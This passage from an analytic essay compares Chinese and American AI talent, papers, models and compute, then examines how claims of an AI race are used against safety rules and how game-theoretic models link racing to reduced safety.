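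This objection does not hold for the two claims that Belfield and Ruhl discuss. Hitler's decision in 1942 had nothing to do with the Manhattan Project, which his advisers knew almost nothing about. Soviet leaders limited their first ICBMs because the missile was clumsy, and they did so three years before the American build-up under President John Kennedy. If anything, that build-up may have encouraged the Soviet one that followed.

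### What the accurate claims had in common

| Claim | Main evidence for it | What was true | Time until correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber gap, 1955 | An air display and guesses about Soviet aims | At most half the bombers forecast for 1960 | About 3 years |
| Missile gap, 1957 | Test flights and guesses about Soviet aims | 10 to 25 launchers in 1961, or fewer | Nearly 4 years |
| German bomb, 1939 | The quality of German physics | No all-out programme | About 5 years |
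| No Soviet bomb before 1950, 1946 | Old uranium surveys and American experience | A test in August 1949 | About 3 years |
| No large Soviet biological programme, 1970s | Little evidence either way | Nearly 50 civilian institutes and factories | 15 years or more |
| 600,000 Chinese engineers, 2005 | Probably a speech | About 350,000 to 440,000 four-year degrees | 5 months |

The corrections came from people who had observed the thing at issue, such as a launch site, the dust from an explosion or an institute's own work. The people who got it wrong had usually estimated something else, such as what Soviet leaders ought to want or how long the same job had taken Americans, and reasoned from that. But observation is unreliable when the rival chooses what the observer sees, as Soviet officials did at the air display.

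Good evidence also had to reach someone who wanted to know whether the claim was true. The Bitterfeld calcium was very direct evidence of a secret programme, but the analysts trusted their uranium figures more. Eisenhower wanted to hold down military spending, so he had a strong reason to study the bomber photographs. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and in September 1961 its intelligence chief still insisted that the Soviets had about 50 launchers. The Army had less to gain from a high count, and its representative had often argued for lower figures.

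Gereffi and Wadhwa's team found no sign of an engineering shortage in American pay and employment data, so they asked universities and ministries what kinds of degrees were being counted. This took no secret intelligence, and anyone at Fortune or the National Academies could have done the same, but neither had much reason to doubt a number that supported its case.

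## Counting AI researchers in China and the United States

Recent counts of AI researchers support opposite claims. In April 2026, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI wrote that the United States has the most AI researchers and developers of any country "by far" (Stanford HAI, 2026), and Fortune (2026) repeated the sentence. Nine months earlier, the data company Digital Science had announced that China's 30,000 active AI researchers formed a talent pool that "dwarfs its rivals" (Ellis, 2025).

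The American claim fails the test of comparability because it rests on data that cover only people outside China. The figures behind it, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes from a company called Zeki, are 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The United States may well lead China on this measure too, but Zeki's data can't show it.

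Digital Science used a much narrower definition than Zeki. It works from a database of publications, while Zeki looks for people who have produced research, data or models. The Economist reported that, on Digital Science's count, China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Digital Science's figure for China is 30,000, so its American figure must be lower. Comparing Zeki's American figure with Digital Science's Chinese one would instead give the United States a lead of over seven to one.

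A strict definition can make the count of AI researchers very small. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) covers 403 consultancies with 3.27 million employees, many of them in firms that sell AI services. It estimates that about 1,100 of these employees, or one in 2,900, do machine-learning research, with a plausible range of about 250 to 3,200.

Digital Science's count also includes students, who make up 47 percent of the Chinese researchers and about 30 percent of the Western ones. Let *C* be the Chinese total and *W* the total for the three Western regions. China has more researchers who have finished their studies only if

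$$0.53\,C > 0.70\,W, \quad \text{or} \quad C > 1.32\,W$$

So a Chinese lead of less than 32 percent over the West would disappear if the count left out students. Students raise the Chinese total much as correspondence students raised the Soviet one, but leaving them all out would overcorrect, because doctoral students do a lot of the world's AI research.

### Where top researchers studied and where they work

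The best dataset covers people who publish at NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious AI conference. For the 2019 and 2022 conferences, MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, recorded where a sample of authors worked and where they had earned their first degrees, a rough proxy for nationality. The Economist then applied the method to 600 papers from the December 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors.

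Which country leads in the 2019 sample depends on whether researchers are counted by where they earned their first degrees or where they worked. Of the 675 researchers, 29 percent had first degrees from China and 20 percent from the United States, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). But 59 percent worked at American institutions and only 11 percent at Chinese ones.

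| NeurIPS | First degree in China | Working in China | Working in the United States | Authors with Chinese first degrees who work in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 11% | 59% | 37% |
| 2022 | nearly half | 28% | 42% | 58% |
| 2025 | 51% | 37% | 32% | 68% |

By 2025 China led on both measures, and the share of authors with American first degrees had fallen to 12 percent. Two changes contributed about equally to China's gain by workplace. The share of authors who started in China rose by a factor of 1.76, and the share of that group who worked in China rose by a factor of 1.84. Either change alone would have raised China's share by workplace from 11 percent to only 19 or 20 percent.

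The United States has also become more dependent on researchers from China. In 2019, about 16 of every 100 authors had a first degree from China and worked in the United States. If they had all returned to China, the United States would still have led by 43 authors to 27. In 2025, only about 11 of every 100 were in that group, but if they had returned, China would have led by 48 to 21.

China's lead by workplace in 2025 is small enough to be partly luck. Co-authors usually work in the same country, so 600 papers carry much less information than 4,000 independent people. In the worst case, where every paper comes wholly from one country, the margin of error on the gap between 37 and 32 percent is

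$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.37 + 0.32 - 0.05^2}{600}} \approx 0.066$$

That is more than six points, on a lead of five. The lead by first degree, 39 points, is in no such doubt.

A country's contribution can also grow while its share falls. NeurIPS accepted about 1,400 papers in 2019 and more than 5,000 in 2025. Even if the number of authors per paper stayed the same, the American contribution roughly doubled over those years, while the Chinese one grew about twelvefold. Because the conference now accepts so many more papers, "top researcher" is also a looser description than it was.

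The count's relevance is harder to judge. The Economist noted that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work for secretive companies. Garfield's index of cited papers missed Soviet scientists in secret institutes, and secrecy now leads a count of conference authors to miss Americans. Industry's contribution to the 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, although companies produced over 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025.

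This also weakens The Economist's projection that top researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one in 2028. The American share would have to fall by about another ten percentage points in three years to reach that ratio. Some of the fall since 2019 probably reflects companies that stopped publishing, and those companies cannot lower the share again in the same way.

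### Who stays and who leaves

Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traced the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked in the United States. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. This is close to an earlier finding by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that nine in ten Chinese nationals who took AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years.

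The Economist's figures seem to conflict with Sheehan and Zhuang's. Among NeurIPS authors from China with graduate degrees from abroad, 12 percent had returned by 2019 and 28 percent by 2025. Both findings can be right because they describe different people. Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who already had American careers in 2019, while the 2025 sample includes many who finished their studies later, when visas were tighter and jobs at home were better. Few of the established researchers have left, but newer graduates are returning more often, as Sheehan and Zhuang themselves warned. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* had already found less movement worldwide, with 42 percent of top researchers working outside their own country in 2022, down from 55 percent in 2019.

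Stanford HAI reported a much more alarming change, an 89 percent fall since 2017 in the number of AI scholars moving to the United States. But the chapter measures net flow, arrivals minus departures, which can fall sharply even when arrivals fall only modestly. For example, if monthly arrivals fell by a sixth, from 300 to 250, while departures rose from 64 to 224, the net flow would fall by 89 percent, from 236 to 26.

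The real figure for 2025 was 26.0. All of Zeki's national figures for that year are multiples of a twelfth, which suggests that they are monthly averages of whole-number counts. If so, the United States gained about 312 people that year, compared with nearly 3,900 in the peak year of 2022. Even the peak added less than 2 percent to a stock of 220,520. The fall is a bad sign for the 2030s, but so far it has had little effect on the number of AI researchers in the country. Zeki's data may also miss many moves between the United States and China.

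The 87 percent retention rate gives every departure equal weight, but a few people can matter a great deal. One of the ten who went back to China was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

### Who built DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American competitors in January 2025. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published their update, which covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors whose affiliations they could find, 145 (53.5 percent) had worked and studied only at Chinese institutions.

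This figure is inexact because they could not place 85 authors. The share would be 65 percent if all 85 had stayed in China throughout, and 41 percent if all had spent time abroad. So roughly half of DeepSeek's authors trained and worked entirely in China.

Commentators have overstated this result. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes a team that was educated entirely in China and frontier AI built by people who never left the country. But 126 of the 271 authors had an affiliation outside China at some point, and 80 had one in the United States. An affiliation can be a short visit, so the claim about education may be closer to the truth than the claim about never leaving. The Economist made the narrower claim that none of R1's core contributors held a foreign degree, which the Hoover data do not contradict.

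Only ten of the 31 core team members who appear as authors on all seven papers, about a third, had a record confined to China, a slightly smaller share than among the other authors. The difference suggests that foreign experience may have added something.

The Hoover researchers also concluded that American institutions have a retention problem, because 70 percent of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors had ended up in China. Their data cannot support this, because they looked only at people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, a group bound to include many who had returned. Measuring how many leave requires following people who start in the United States, as Sheehan and Zhuang did. The Hoover finding that the length of an American stay did not predict return rests on 13 people who spent five or more years there, too few for a firm conclusion.

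Their case about independence from the United States is much stronger. About half of DeepSeek's authors had no foreign training, and the company built models that ranked among the world's best. One such company is enough to show that this is possible. The citation counts add less. The median author's total rose from 249 to 681 in a year, but much of that rise came from the success of DeepSeek's own papers, so it cannot explain that success.

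### Degrees, papers and patents

The White House's *AI Talent Report* (January 2025) states that China produces more AI-relevant bachelor's degrees and doctorates than the United States, and that its output is growing faster. There is no sign that this comparison repeats the error of the 2005 engineer counts, which mixed short courses with full degrees, although deciding which degrees are "relevant to AI" takes a lot of judgement. Nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates from American universities go to people who are not American citizens. As long as most of them stay, the United States gains more AI researchers than its own citizens would supply, so immigration policy matters almost as much as the universities do.

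The same document states that the United States produces a larger share of top AI researchers. But at NeurIPS in 2019, more researchers already had first degrees from China than from the United States. The White House may have been counting by where researchers took their doctorates, in which case both statements would be true.

Counts of AI papers put China ahead of the United States, but they differ widely on the total number of papers and each country's share. Stanford HAI found about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, while Digital Science found 60,000. Stanford HAI puts China's share at 17.8 percent and the United States' at 7.3 percent. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) gives shares of 35.9 and 12.0 percent for 2025.

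Most of the difference between the two counts comes from how they treat missing addresses. Stanford HAI could not assign 39 percent of its publications to any country. Leaving those out raises China's share to 29 percent and the American share to 12 percent, the same American share as in the other study. China then leads by 2.4 to 1 in Stanford HAI's count and 3 to 1 in the other.

Counting papers reveals little about their quality, so comparing the most-cited ones is a fairer test. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021, 64 had an American author and 33 a Chinese one. For 2024 the figures were 46 and 41. The United States still led, but China would not have narrowed the gap that quickly by publishing only weak papers. Papers with authors from both countries count for both, so part of China's rise may come from joint work with Americans.

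Patents show the largest Chinese lead but are the weakest evidence. China granted about 98,000 AI patents in 2024 and the United States about 16,000. Yet American patents received 52 percent of all citations to AI patents between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 30 percent. Patent examiners and inventors mostly cite their own country's patents, so these citation shares favour countries whose inventors cite a lot. Still, 44 percent of Chinese AI patents had no citations, compared with 19 percent of American ones.

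### How far behind Chinese models are

Degrees and papers matter in this contest because they are supposed to predict who will build the best AI, but the models can also be compared directly. One common method measures how much earlier a closed model reached the same score as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, this gives a rough measure of China's lag.

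*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, puts the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker that uses the same index, shows the lag shrinking from nearly ten months in December 2024 to 2 to 3.5 months by mid-2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, covers only cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

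| Comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, mid-2026 | 2 to 3.5 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, December 2026 (Raschka) | about 3 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Cybersecurity tasks, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The estimates for public and private benchmarks are older than the others, and the lag has probably shrunk since. The difference between the two still matters because a company can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or by accident when the questions leak into its training data, but cannot easily do so with private ones. A lag measured on well-known benchmarks is therefore probably too short.

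Companies also choose what to publish. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 with scores on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them. But Artificial Analysis, which had no model of its own to sell, ranked K3 third in the world. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects called it "a true frontier model" that Moonshot had built with far fewer resources than its American rivals.

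All of these figures compare models that the public can use. Let *L* be the measured lag, and let *h* be how long each side keeps a finished model to itself before release. The real gap *G* between the laboratories is

$$G = L + h_{\text{US}} - h_{\text{China}}$$

If the measured lag is three months, and American companies hold their best models back for four months while Chinese companies wait only one, the real gap is six months. These waiting times are hypothetical, and outsiders do not know the true ones. The leading American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. Chinese companies may have some too, and the best Chinese model may not be open.

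Chinese developers may also be keeping the lag short partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek doing this. A laboratory that relied on distillation could stay three months behind indefinitely but could not overtake the leader. Nobody has published a figure for how much of China's progress distillation explains.

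A lag of the same number of months also matters more when progress speeds up. If models now improve twice as fast as they did two years ago, a three-month lag today is as large a difference in ability as a six-month lag was then.

### Compute

The gap in compute is much wider than the gap in models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

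This comparison of single sites is more relevant to the largest training run a company can attempt than to a country's total compute. Fourteen sites like Horinger would equal one Colossus 2 on paper. Totals by country are harder to find. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and says that Huawei supplied a small but growing share. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, so Huawei's share is not China's total. The report also says that the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. That figure counts a small server building the same as Colossus 2, so it is as poor a guide to AI capability as a count of all engineers was to Soviet research.

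Comparisons of spending have similar problems. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, a ratio of 23 to 1. That ratio leaves out state money, which matters more in China, and doesn't adjust for the lower cost of Chinese engineers. The true ratio is surely smaller, though closing a gap of that size would take a lot of state money.

### The case that Chinese talent is a growing strength

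The best argument for taking Chinese talent seriously is that Chinese companies have much less compute than American ones, yet their best models are only months behind. Skilled people are an obvious possible explanation, since they can find ways to train a good model on fewer or weaker chips.

Distillation could also be part of the answer, but probably not all of it. DeepSeek's papers collected citations quickly because researchers elsewhere used the methods in them, and researchers have no need to cite a method that came from copying another model's answers. The Chinese share of the most-cited papers also suggests that distillation is not the whole explanation.

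These companies have a large pool of graduates to hire from. Nine of the ten universities where the most 2025 NeurIPS authors earned their first degrees were Chinese. Tsinghua University alone accounted for 4 percent of authors, compared with 1 percent for MIT, the leading American institution. About two fifths of Chinese students take science, technology, engineering or mathematics, roughly double the American share. Ellis reported that 156 Chinese institutions each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024. China can therefore staff several strong laboratories even if many of its best graduates leave, and fewer of them now do.

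Chinese-trained researchers also do much of the work in American laboratories, which is a strength for the United States as long as they stay. When Meta set up its superintelligence lab in 2025, half of the lab's researchers were from China, according to a leaked staff list. The Economist examined 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 percent had a Chinese degree, although some of the contributors worked in marketing and design.

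China mostly compares well with the Soviet Union here. Soviet science suffered from poor equipment and from managers with no reason to adopt new ideas. Chinese AI companies compete for customers and can make their founders rich. Their weak point is equipment, because American export controls restrict the chips they can buy. They can still rent or buy far more equipment than a Soviet physicist could.

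Soviet industry was especially bad at spreading inventions, and China also looks strong in this area. Stanford HAI found that 54 percent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China. Many of those robots use little AI, so the figure is mainly evidence that Chinese factories adopt new machinery readily. Sheehan and Zhuang reported that many American start-ups now build on Kimi and on Alibaba's Qwen models because they are good and cheap. Estimates of how many months China lags behind do not measure any of this. A country whose best model is half a year behind, but which uses AI in far more factories and offices, could gain more from AI than the leader does.

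The claim that Chinese AI talent is a real and growing strength is much better supported than the claim of a Soviet lead in scientists was in 1957. Every count that uses the same definition for both countries and covers several years shows China gaining, and China's models are further evidence of this. American companies keep much of their best work secret, which makes China look stronger in any count of papers, and the United States still released more notable models in 2025, 59 to China's 35. These facts weaken the case but don't overturn it.

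### Headcounts when AI does much of the work

National totals of AI researchers are only an indirect guide to who can build a frontier model. DeepSeek's seven papers have 356 authors, about 1 percent of the 30,000 active researchers whom Digital Science counted in China. Another 10,000 graduates might include a few more people of that calibre, or none.

The connection is looser still now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. A researcher there directs AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and the number of agents depends on compute. Let *N* be a laboratory's researchers, *k* the number of agents that each of them can usefully direct, and *A* the number of agents that its chips can run. The number of agents at work is then

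$$\min(kN,\; A)$$

In a hypothetical comparison, one laboratory has 500 researchers and enough chips to run 100,000 AI agents. The other has 1,000 researchers but 7 percent as many chips, enough for 7,000 agents.

| Agents each researcher can direct | Laboratory with 500 researchers | Laboratory with 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 14 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 50 | 25,000 | 7,000 |

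If each researcher can supervise only a few AI agents, the laboratory with more researchers gets more done. If each can supervise more than 14, the laboratory with more chips gets more done, and its rival would gain nothing by hiring another thousand people. As AI becomes more independent, headcount therefore becomes a worse predictor of research output and compute a better one.

This simple model leaves out differences in the quality of the agents, which probably favour the leader. The laboratory with the best unreleased model can use it for its own research, so a short lag in public models may hide a larger difference in research speed. The simple model also treats all researchers as equal. If agents take over the routine work, people will be left to decide which experiments to run and to notice when a result is wrong, and a few very good people may matter more than before. A count of graduates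 would then no longer be useful, though a count of top researchers still would be.

Paper counts will also become harder to interpret, because AI makes papers easier to write. A rise in Chinese or American publications after 2025 could mean more research, or the same research split into more papers.

The number of trained people could still matter for two reasons. Bringing AI into hospitals, factories and government offices takes many ordinary engineers who know the local work. Chips may also stop being scarce in China. If Huawei closed the production gap, the laboratory with 1,000 researchers in the example would no longer run out of agents first, and its larger staff would count again. Both possibilities favour the country with more trained people, but they concern the next ten years and cannot be tested with headcounts from 2025 and 2026.

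## What claims of an AI race do to safety

A race claim is a claim that two or more actors are competing to reach a decisive AI capability first, so that delay means losing. Someone who believes only that China has more AI researchers might want the United States to train more, but belief in a race also gives people a reason to object to anything that takes time, including safety tests, waiting periods and laws.

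Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that both talk of an AI race and the race itself could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They also thought the talk had a real basis, because companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership in AI.

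### Who makes race claims

American fears of losing an AI race to China began in 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. China's State Council had just published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in government funding. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

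Since then Americans have used the race with China to argue for very different policies.

| Who | What the race was a reason to do |
|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, 2018 | Avoid restricting facial recognition |
| Scale AI, a defence contractor | Spend more on military AI |
| The Biden administration, 2022 | Stop exports of advanced chips to China |
| Nvidia | Sell American chips more freely |
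| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, 2024 | Reject a Californian bill on safety testing |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Build data centres faster and loosen copyright limits on training data |

Claims of a race can't settle chip policy if they are used to argue both for selling chips and for withholding them. In most of these cases, speakers favored the policy that suited their business. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." A claim can still be true when the speaker benefits from it, and Transformer discloses connections of its own. Its main funder also paid for two think tanks close to the Biden administration's China policy, and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

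There is plenty of evidence, mostly from their own statements, that people use race claims to oppose safety rules. California's bill SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Vance as an example of the "Regulation Sacrifice", its term for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win.

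In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban said that without it the United States would lose to China. In July, the Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan by declaring that the country was in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state rules, but also for research on controlling AI and federal tests of frontier models for national security risks.

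Any effect of race claims on these decisions has to be inferred. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he stressed that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, although opponents could have made the same race argument against it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban on state AI laws, but in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court.

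On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that R1 showed Trump was right to revoke the order. But Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke it, so R1 can't have been the reason, though a more general belief in the race may have been.

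A race claim is also harder to correct than a manpower claim. The ratio behind the bubble Kaiser describes had a source that anyone could look up, while the claim that America must beat China contains no number to check.

### The case that the race is real

The best argument for racing does not depend on who has more researchers, or even on a large lead. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call it the dominance doctrine. It runs as follows:

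1. AI becomes able to do most AI research itself.
2. The country with the best AI then improves fastest, so even a small lead grows.
3. The leader uses its AI to develop weapons, cyberattacks and missile defences that its rival can't match, perhaps even ones that defeat nuclear deterrence.
4. The leader can stop everyone else's AI programmes, or set the terms on which they continue.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who has done much to spread this argument, thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". If so, the measured lead of about three months that American models have over Chinese ones is large enough to matter, but so small that American developers could lose it.

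The first step looked speculative a few years ago but is much less so now. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors.

People who believe in the race also argue that if AI is dangerous and somebody is going to build it, a careful developer should get there first, with enough of a lead to stop and test. This works only if the lead lasts. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Amodei's view in January that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for AI would very likely fall within those years. On this view, export controls preserve the lead while American companies use part of it for safety.

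Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, also think the competition is real, but they divide it into five races. The two countries compete to invent better AI, to use it in their armed forces, to use it in their economies and to supply it to the rest of the world. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which they think both should avoid. They think the United States has a narrow lead in inventing AI but is in a weaker position elsewhere, so it could reach the frontier first and still lose the wider competition.

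The weakest step in the dominance doctrine is the claim that better AI leads to military dominance. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy and allies also matter.

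Critics also doubt that China is running the race Americans describe. According to Transformer, the Chinese government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. The government has not gathered the country's chips into one programme, which a serious attempt at AGI would probably require. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

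This is evidence about what Chinese leaders intend, but published plans can omit a secret programme, as happened with Soviet biological weapons. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all say they want to build AGI, and Chinese models are close behind American ones regardless of the plans. Intentions also change. In 1963, American analysts saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match the number of American missiles, but within ten years it had more.

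Abiri assumes for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether dropping safety rules would help win it. Dropping them would help only if the lead lasted, the rules had been slowing companies down a lot, and the extra speed made the country safer overall. He doubts all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by weakening safeguards would soon be gone.

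That is a strong reason not to give up lasting protections for a temporary lead, but it is an equally strong reason to doubt that a lead can be used to gain time for safety. Abiri is less convincing on how much rules slow innovation. As he notes, much of the research on that question deals with environmental rules. A carmaker that has to meet an emissions standard can go on making cars, whereas a laboratory that has to wait 90 days before using its best model loses that time.

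### A model of racing and safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how much safety a developer would give up to win an AI race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends their model.

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

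Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − *D*. Letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). So the follower tries to overtake only if

$$s - D > s(1 - e), \quad \text{that is, if} \quad s > \frac{D}{e}$$

The leader chooses as much safety as it can without being overtaken, which is *s* = *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D* is larger than *e*.

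| Lead the leader believes it has | Enmity | Safety chosen | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

If the true lead is 0.4 in all three rows, the leader in the second row has needlessly quadrupled the risk of disaster, since its rival could not have overtaken it at a safety level of 0.8. That leader has underestimated its lead, as the United States did when it feared a missile gap.

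Race claims can also raise the risk by increasing enmity. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Anyone who takes this literally considers a Chinese victory worse than any possible disaster, which puts *e* at 1 or higher. In the table, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 triples the risk even though the leader knows exactly how far ahead it is.

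Overestimating a lead is also dangerous, but less predictably. Suppose the true lead is 0.1 and the leader, believing it is 0.4, chooses a safety level of 0.8. A follower that can see the leader's choice wins with a safety level of almost 0.7, and the risk is about 30 percent. A follower that can't see it, and expects the leader to choose 0.2, may drop to 0.1 and win with a risk of 90 percent.

Accurate information doesn't necessarily make the race safer. Armstrong and his colleagues found that, on average, the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. Suppose two teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 0.5, with enmity of 0.5. If both teams know both capabilities, the lead averages a third of that range, about 0.17, so safety averages 0.33 and the risk is 67 percent.

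Now suppose that neither team knows even its own capability. Each has an even chance of winning, so a small increase *x* in a team's safety is worth *x*/2 to it. The increase also lowers its chance of winning by *x*/0.5, and each lost victory costs it *e* × *s*. The two effects balance when

$$\frac{1}{2} = \frac{e\,s}{0.5}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = 0.5$$

The risk is then 50 percent. Teams that know nothing are safer on average because they can't find out that the race is close. Belfield and Ruhl's advice to get better intelligence before joining a race therefore helps most when it shows that the race is not close. In this model, an accurate report that the lead is only 0.1 would raise the risk to 80 percent.

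The model may make racing look worse than it is by assuming that a single winner takes everything and that the teams can't make an agreement, inspect each other or answer to a regulator. It may also make racing look safer than it is by assuming that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The lead is measured in units of safety, so nobody can convert a lag of three months into a value of *D*.

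The model also gives some support to people who want the United States to stay ahead, because a larger true lead results in more safety. But it matters how a country gets that lead. Export controls widen it by slowing the rival. Speeding up at home also widens it, but gives everyone less time to study AI at each level of capability, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider a main danger of racing. They add that fierce competition moves people and AI systems from safety research to making models more capable.

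### Shared disasters, inspections and an experiment

The results of these models depend heavily on who would suffer from a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who skip precautions bear the risk themselves, which gives them some reason to be careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that hits everybody and finds that players race no matter how large the catastrophe is.

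Suppose, for example, that being first is worth 10 and being second is worth −10, and that deployment by either country brings a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe that does each of them harm *C*. A country that is sure its rival will deploy gets 10 − 0.3*C* by going first and −10 − 0.3*C* by waiting, so going first is better by 20, however large *C* is. *C* would matter again if waiting could persuade the rival to wait too. The argument therefore depends largely on whether China would go ahead whatever the United States did, and people who claim there is a race usually assume it would.

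Inspection changes the incentives more directly. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which developers who ignore safety move faster, but outsiders may find them out and customers then reject their products. Suppose the market is worth 6 and an unsafe developer moves twice as fast as a safe rival. The unsafe developer gets 4, whereas two safe developers would get 3 each. A one in four chance of exposure reduces its expected share to 3, which removes the advantage. This deterrent works for companies that sell to the public but not for a secret military programme.

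In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development while watching an opponent. They responded to the opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The players were not running companies and risked nothing like a real disaster, so the result is weak evidence of how often a laboratory would cut corners. It does suggest that telling people they are losing could change their behaviour even if they aren't.

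### What laboratories have done under competition

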